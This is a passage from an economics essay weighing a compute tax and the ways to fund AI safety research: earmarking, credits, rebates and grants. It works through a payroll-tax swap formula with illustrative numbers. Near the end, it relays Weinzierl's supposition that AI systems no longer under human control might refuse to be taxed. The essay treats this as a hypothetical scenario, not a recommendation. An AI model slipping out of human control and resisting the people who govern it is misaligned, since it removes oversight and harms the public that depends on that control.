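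Safety research makes AI less dangerous but doesn't replace it the way a wind farm can replace a coal plant. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a version of their model in which scientists either make machines more productive or reduce the pollution from existing ones. Research subsidies can still prevent a disaster in this version, but they have to be permanent instead of temporary, and they slow growth because fewer scientists work on productivity. If the comparison holds, subsidies for safety research would also have to be permanent.

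A compute tax is also worse than a carbon tax at encouraging the right research. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion et al.) used patents from 80 countries and found that carmakers develop more clean technology when taxes make fuel more expensive. Drivers will pay more for an electric car to avoid the fuel tax. A developer can reduce its compute tax by training an equally capable model with less computing, which may help it build more dangerous models later, but making its model safer doesn't lower the tax. This strengthens the case for a separate safety subsidy.

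This doesn't mean one policy should fund the other. Acemoglu and colleagues assume the government can raise any money it needs without distorting people's choices. In Fischer and Newell's best package, the emissions charge would raise more than $10 billion a year while the subsidies would cost a little over $1 billion, judging by the prices and quantities they report.

### Reserving the revenue for research

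Earmarking would give all of a compute tax's revenue to safety research, however much or little that was. The amount could change for reasons unrelated to how much research is worth doing:

| Event | Revenue from a training tax | Value of more safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Developers race to train larger models | Rises | Probably rises |
| New methods halve the computing a given model needs | May fall | Little changed, or higher |
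| Training moves abroad | Falls | Little changed |
| A treaty halts the largest training runs | Falls sharply | May rise, if researchers use the pause to prepare |

The first event is the best argument for earmarking, because the research budget would grow with the danger. In the other three, the research could lose money when it was still needed, or needed most. Revenue falls as the tax works better. Faivre and Cen describe a tax on the AI sector as a steady source of revenue for overseeing AI. A tax on electricity or AI revenue might be fairly steady, but a training tax would not be, because spending on training has been growing too fast.

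Even steady revenue would match the best research budget only by coincidence. If the value of one more dollar of research equals $5 divided by the budget in billions, it falls from $5 at a budget of $1 billion to $1 at a budget of $5 billion. With M at 1.154, the best budget would then be about $4.3 billion, however much the compute tax raises.

If the tax raises $7.5 billion and all of it goes to research, the last $3.2 billion would have done more good as a payroll tax cut, and society loses about $900 million. If the tax raises only $2 billion and Congress adds nothing, society misses a gain of about $1.2 billion. These figures use an invented value for research, but any rule that gives research all the revenue can overfund or underfund it in the same way.

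A fund can spread uneven revenue over several years. The Massachusetts Senate's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025) would create an AI fund that officials could spend without further approval from the legislature. Any money left at the end of the year would stay in the fund instead of returning to the state's general budget. The bill contains no new tax, and it would let the fund support AI companies and AI research in general without reserving any money for safety. A federal fund for safety research could also end up supporting general AI work if Congress did not review its spending.

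Earmarking also cannot stop Congress from cutting other safety spending when the new money arrives. The federal government currently has little safety spending to cut, so most of the new money would probably be additional at first. Later, nobody would know what Congress would have spent without the tax.

A better rule would give research a fixed amount, such as $2 billion a year, and use the remaining revenue to cut the payroll tax. Congress could review the amount every few years and cover any shortfall from general taxes. Research would keep the political advantage of being part of a tax bill, and its budget would not depend on how many chips developers used that year.

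### Tax credits, rebates and grants

*AI Security Tax Incentive*, a March 2025 memo from the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a ten-year, 25 percent tax credit for companies' safety research. To qualify, developers would have to spend more on this research than in the previous year, publish their findings and maintain a public plan for managing risks. The credit would cover eight broad areas, from protecting models against attack to studying how people and AI work together.

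The memo's main example is OpenAI, which promised 20 percent of its computing power to a safety team in 2023 and disbanded the team less than a year later. One of the team's leaders complained that the team had struggled to get enough computing power. A credit makes such promises cheaper to keep, but a company in a close race may still prefer to use its chips for a new product.

In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel illustrates the group's proposal with a hypothetical developer that spends $40 million on qualifying research. He says the developer would pay no tax on $10 million of its income, an amount equal to a quarter of that spending. At the 21 percent corporate rate, this exemption would save the developer $2.1 million, while a tax credit would save it the full $10 million. Congress would therefore have to specify which it meant.

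With a true credit, the result depends on what the developer would have spent anyway. If it would have spent $30 million, the government pays $10 million for $10 million of extra research. If it would have spent $38 million, the government pays the same amount for only $2 million of extra research, so each extra dollar of research has to be worth at least $1.77. A growing company would often spend more than in the previous year even without the credit, so requiring an increase helps less than it seems to. Congress could instead pay the credit only on the increase, but spending more this year would then raise the developer's baseline for next year, which weakens the incentive.

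Haykel suggests that the government could pay the credit in cash to developers without taxable profits, or let them sell it. Otherwise, the credit would favour Google over OpenAI and Anthropic.

*Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025) proposes a research credit along with several other measures. Companies could deduct safety research on better terms than research that only makes models more capable, and customers would get a credit for buying AI products certified as safe. Developers of unsafe AI would face tax surcharges and have to repay earlier tax benefits. Since companies can already deduct the cost of domestic research immediately, better terms for safety research would mean either letting them deduct more than they spend on it or making them wait to deduct other research.

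Arbel recognises that companies may present ordinary work as safety research, or "safety-washing". He proposes detailed records and industry benchmarks, and notes that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has experience judging claims for the existing research credit. However, the IRS usually has to decide whether something is research at all. It is harder to decide whether research on a model's behaviour makes the model safer or just easier to sell, and experts often disagree.

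A rebate on computing used for safety research would protect that research from a training tax, but it would not fund work that uses little computing. Like the exemption discussed earlier, it would reward mislabelling. With a 10 percent tax and a full rebate, a developer would save 10 cents for each dollar of training that it passed off as safety research. If it could also claim a 25 percent credit, it would save 35 cents. The government could limit the rebate to a fixed share of each developer's computing, such as 10 percent. This would cap the lost revenue, but it would also remove the incentive to do safety research beyond that share.

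Ordinary appropriations, in which Congress votes money each year for agencies to spend on research and grants, avoid much of this problem because experts can judge proposals before paying for them:

| | Who chooses the research | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax credit | Developers | Reaches work on unreleased models | Pays for work already planned |
| Rebate on safety computing | Developers | Protects safety work from a compute tax | Rewards relabelling |
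| Appropriations | Agencies and expert reviewers | Congress can set the budget directly | Funding can change every year |

Grants can also support research that developers would rather not see, such as independent tests of their models. The main limitation of grants is that university researchers often cannot examine the most capable models or get enough computing power to study them. Congress could require developers to give approved researchers access as a condition of any credit or rebate.

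Appropriations are therefore the better way to fund most public safety research, with a small credit for work that only developers can do, and neither requires a compute tax.

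## One compute tax calculated under different tax systems

A 10 percent compute tax can leave people better or worse off, depending on the taxes and subsidies already in place. A single formula can combine the mechanisms described so far and compare their sizes. The round numbers used here are illustrative, not estimates of a real tax's effects.

### The formula

Suppose the government raises a compute tax by enough to collect one more dollar if nobody used less computing. It spends whatever it actually collects on cutting the payroll tax. Leaving out any reduction in harm, people's gain per dollar is

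(M − 1)(1 − f) − Me(r − s)

Some of these letters had other meanings in earlier formulas. Here they stand for the following:

- M is what society gives up when the government raises one more dollar by taxing wages. The examples start with 1.3, the figure Vickrey used for New York.
- f is the interaction loss as a share of its size in Bovenberg and de Mooij's simple economy. In most of the earlier examples, it is also the share of the tax that workers bear through higher prices or lower pay.
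- e is the percentage by which the use of computing falls when its price rises by 1 percent.
- r is the tax as a share of the price that users pay.
- s is the existing subsidy as a share of the same price.

The expression (M − 1)(1 − f) is the net gain in the labour market. Each dollar of payroll tax cut produces a gain of M − 1, and the interaction effect offsets a share f of that gain.

The expression Me(r − s) is the loss from using less computing. An extra dollar of tax leads people to give up e dollars' worth of computing, which they valued at r − s more per dollar than it cost to provide. Multiplying by M accounts for the revenue the government has to replace.

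If f is 1 and s is 0, the labour-market gain disappears and only −Mer is left. This is the result for the simple economy, −Mt(−X′), expressed in percentages.

Parry, Williams and Goulder (1998), in *When Can Carbon Abatement Policies Increase Welfare?*, derived the formula for a carbon tax without a subsidy. In their model, f depends on whether goods that take a lot of fossil fuel to make are stronger or weaker substitutes for leisure than other goods, so f can be above 1. This may be true of a tax on AI tools that people use mainly at work.

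*Fiscal Interactions and Climate Change Policy* (Goulder, 2013) gives two requirements for a second dividend. The tax system must already be inefficient in a way unrelated to the harm, and the swap must reduce that inefficiency enough to cover its other costs. In the formula, this means that f is below 1 or s is above 0. Goulder also mentions economies where many people work for undeclared cash. These workers pay no wage tax but do pay higher prices, so the swap spreads the burden more evenly.

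### Five tax systems

The table changes one assumption at a time from a benchmark of M = 1.3, f = 1, e = 0.5, r = 0.10 and s = 0. All results are in cents per dollar of tax.

| Tax system | Changed assumption | Labour market | Less computing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | None | 0 | −6.5 | −6.5 |
| Computing is subsidised | s = 0.15 | 0 | +3.3 | +3.3 |
| Rents remove half the interaction effect | f = 0.5 | +15.0 | −6.5 | +8.5 |
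| Computing replaces labour | f = −0.2 | +36.0 | −6.5 | +29.5 |
| Computing moves easily | e = 3 | 0 | −39.0 | −39.0 |

In the benchmark, the sum is (0.3 × 0) − (1.3 × 0.5 × 0.10) = −0.065, a loss of 6.5 cents. People give up 50 cents of computing that they valued at 5 cents more than it cost to provide. The government also loses 5 cents of revenue, and replacing it through wage taxes costs society another 1.5 cents.

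An e of 0.5 is in line with estimates for business investment in general, though AI developers may respond quite differently. Keightley and Gravelle (2025), in *Marginal Effective Tax Rates*, calculated for Congress that the 2025 tax law reduced the cost of using business assets by 2.3 percent and would raise investment by 1.4 percent. Those figures imply an elasticity of about 0.6.

A 15 percent subsidy leads people to use too much computing even before the tax. If a developer pays $3 for a chip hour, including 30 cents of tax, and subsidies cover another 45 cents, the hour costs $3.15 to provide. Giving up an hour that is worth $3 to the developer therefore saves a net 15 cents. This gain shrinks as the tax rises and disappears when the tax equals the subsidy.

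A subsidy of 15 percent is probably high. A sales tax exemption like Virginia's and the immediate write-off are together worth about 8 percent of a server's price, and a developer would have to claim the research credit as well to get close to 15 percent. At s = 0.08, the swap loses 1.3 cents.

When f is 0.5, owners of scarce chips bear half the tax. The payroll tax cut still gains 30 cents, but the interaction loss is only 15 cents. The table keeps e at 0.5 so that only f changes. In practice, buyers who bear only half the tax would cut their use by half as much. An e of 0.25 would raise the gain to 11.8 cents but also halve the reduction in harm.

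A negative f means that the tax raises workers' pay, here by 20 cents per dollar of tax, so others must lose $1.20. The evidence so far does not support such a large effect. In the earlier calculation based on young workers' jobs, a $37 billion tax raised their pay by about $2.3 billion. If workers otherwise bore the whole tax, that would lower f only from 1 to 0.94, and the swap would still lose 4.7 cents.

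If e is 3, an extra dollar of tax drives away $3 worth of computing. The government gains 70 cents because it loses 30 cents in tax on the computing that leaves. Users lose another 30 cents by giving up that computing or moving it to less suitable places, and replacing the lost revenue costs 9 cents more. The value of 3 is an assumption, since nobody has measured how readily training would move between countries.

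### Combining the cases

A high e increases the harm from a bad tax, but it also increases the gain from removing a subsidy. With a 15 percent subsidy and an e of 3, the gain rises from 3.3 cents to 19.5 cents, because more of the computing would not have been done without the subsidy.

Rents help less when computing is mobile. When f is 0.5, the swap loses 24 cents if e is 3, and it produces a gain only if e is below about 1.15. The loss may be larger in a small country such as Britain, where f would be close to 1.

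These amounts are small compared with the economy. If leading developers spend $100 billion a year on computing for training, each extra percentage point of tax comes to about $1 billion. The results in the table then range from a loss of $390 million, or about $1.15 per American, to a gain of $295 million, or about 87 cents.

The tax in the benchmark is justified if the 50 cents' worth of computing that people give up would have done at least 6.5 cents of harm, or 13 cents per dollar spent on it. That is well below the harm done by the chip hour in earlier examples, which is about 33 cents per dollar. If nine-tenths of the $3 worth of computing that relocates continues abroad, only 30 cents' worth stops, and the threshold rises to $1.30 of harm per dollar spent on it.

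All five cases also assume that the government cuts the payroll tax. If it sends out equal payments instead, the benchmark loss grows to about 35 cents, and the gain from rents becomes a loss of about 20 cents. Free permits have a similar drawback. In Parry and colleagues' simulations of the American economy, cutting carbon emissions by 5 percent cost almost six times as much with free permits as with a tax that paid for lower wage taxes.

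### How much depends on M

Supporters of tax swaps often point to the high cost of existing taxes. The next table repeats the five cases with different values of M, again in cents per dollar of tax:

| Tax system | M = 1 | M = 1.05 | M = 1.15 | M = 1.3 | M = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | −5.0 | −5.3 | −5.8 | −6.5 | −7.5 |
| Computing is subsidised | +2.5 | +2.6 | +2.9 | +3.3 | +3.8 |
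| Rents, f = 0.5 | −5.0 | −2.8 | +1.8 | +8.5 | +17.5 |
| Computing replaces labour, f = −0.2 | −5.0 | +0.8 | +12.3 | +29.5 | +52.5 |
| Computing moves easily, e = 3 | −30.0 | −31.5 | −34.5 | −39.0 | −45.0 |

As in the simple economy, a higher M makes the results worse in the benchmark and mobile cases because lost revenue costs more to replace. It helps slightly in the subsidy case because giving up subsidised computing saves the government money.

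M matters much more when f is well below 1. Raising M from 1.15 to 1.5 adds about 16 cents to the gain from rents and 40 cents to the gain when computing replaces labour. With no subsidy and e at 0.5, M makes no difference when f is 0.95, and a higher M reduces the gain when f is above 0.95.

The swap produces a gain only if f is below about 0.78 when M is 1.3, or below about 0.62 when M is 1.15. If computing is mobile and M is 1.3, f would have to be below −0.3, which means the tax would have to raise workers' pay considerably.

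Estimates of M vary enough to affect the calculated gain. Parry and colleagues estimate M at about 1.22 with the same 40 percent wage tax that gave 1.154 in the earlier examples. Their figure is higher because they assume the government returns the extra revenue as payments, which leave people with less need to work. With M at 1.22, the gain from rents is 4.9 cents.

### When labour earns a smaller share of income

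The swap replaces taxes on wages, so its value depends on how much the government still relies on them. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a wage tax can raise as AI takes over more work. If α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital and ε is the elasticity of labour supply, the maximum revenue as a share of output is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

The formula holds the amount of capital and the consumption tax constant. With ε at 0.5, it gives these results:

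| Labour's share of income | Tax rate that raises the most | Maximum revenue, share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 40% | 83% | 33% |
| 20% | 91% | 18% |
| 5% | 98% | 5% |

These are upper limits, not recommended rates. American taxes now raise about a quarter of output in total. If labour's share fell below about 29 percent, a wage tax alone could not raise that much.

Workers could still earn more than they do now. If output tripled while labour's share of output fell from 60 percent to 30, total wages would rise by half. Weinzierl (2025) also makes this point in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, but expects governments to rely more on consumption taxes, partly to spread the gains from AI.

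ITIF (2026) doubts that AI will shrink tax revenue. It calculates that revenue would fall only if labour's share dropped from 57 percent to about 52 percent in a single year, and that economic growth would make up the loss by the following year. Labour's share has fallen by an average of only 0.1 percent a year over the past 73 years. But that history is a weak guide to the effects of AI that can do most jobs, and a government whose spending grows with the economy needs its revenue to grow too.

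M might rise before it falls. Suppose labour's share of output drops from 60 percent to 40 percent, and the government still wants to raise 24 percent of output from wages. It would have to increase the wage tax from 40 percent to 60 percent. With a labour supply elasticity of 0.2, M would rise from 1.15 to 1.43 under the earlier formula. If f is 0.5, the compute tax swap would then gain about 14 cents per dollar.

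### Two stages

Korinek and Lockwood expect governments to move away from wage taxes. In their first stage, AI does most of the work but people still account for most consumption, so a consumption tax becomes the main source of revenue. They estimate that replacing all American taxes with a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5 percent. The tax would take about 27 cents of each dollar a worker earned and spent, which would put M at about 1.08. Taxes on land and other rents could lower M further.

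If M fell to 1.05, the swap would lose money even with f at 0.5:

(0.05 × 0.5) − (1.05 × 0.5 × 0.10) = −0.028

There is little labour distortion to relieve, so the payroll tax cut gains only 5 cents per dollar, and the interaction effect cancels half of that. Giving up computing costs 5.3 cents, hardly less than before. Raising the tax would still produce a slight gain if the rate were below about 4.8 percent.

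This would change little if AI replaced workers. With f at −0.2 and M at 1.05, the swap gains less than a cent. The payroll tax cut may therefore be worth least when people worry most about losing their jobs to AI.

In the second stage, autonomous AI systems own most of the capital and reinvest most of what they produce. A tax on human consumption would not reach those resources, so Korinek and Lockwood would tax the AI systems' capital, perhaps through their computing hardware. They compare this tax to harvesting a growing tree, because taking more now leaves less to grow.

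In the main case, the best yearly tax equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent. If AI capital would otherwise grow by 20 percent a year, the tax would slow its growth to about 15 percent. If people are less willing to give up consumption now for more later, the best tax rises to about 11 percent and growth falls to about 7 percent.

This would be a reason to tax computing, but not a double dividend, because hardly any wage tax would be left to cut and the revenue would support people directly.

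Weinzierl has doubts about the second stage. If people still control AI, he thinks ordinary capital taxes would work well enough, because discouraging some investment matters little in a world of abundance. If people no longer control AI, it is unclear why AI systems would let anyone tax them.

### Larger taxes, fairness and uncertainty

The formula measures the effect of a small increase in a tax that is already 10 percent. Earlier increases do less damage, so raising the tax from zero to 10 percent costs about 3.3 cents per dollar in the benchmark, compared with 6.5 cents for the small increase. With f at 0.5, the whole tax gains about 11.8 cents per dollar, compared with 8.5 cents for the small increase.

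In Bento and Jacobsen's model of scarce fuel, further emissions cuts stop adding to the gain once emissions have fallen by about 6 percent, but the tax swap as a whole still yields a gain until the reduction reaches about 11 percent. A government that looked only at the total gain could therefore set the tax too high. When the tax is large, f and e also change, because the tax uses up the available rent and companies find more ways to avoid paying it.

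The formula gives a dollar the same weight whoever receives it. Someone who values a chip owner's dollar at 70 cents would add 15 cents to the gain if chip owners bear half the tax. But wage taxes redistribute income too, so the same person should probably use a lower M. If M is 1, the labour-market gain disappears whatever f is, and only the subsidy case has a gain.

Uncertainty is harder to handle because the inputs may change together. Suppose there are two equally likely futures. In one, AI mostly helps workers, so f is 1 and M is 1.3. In the other, AI replaces them and the government has already cut wage taxes, so f is −0.2 and M is 1.05. The swap loses 6.5 cents in the first future and gains 0.8 cents in the second, an average loss of about 2.9 cents. Putting the average values of f and M into the formula instead gives a gain of 4.6 cents, which is misleading because neither future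 combines a low f with a high M.
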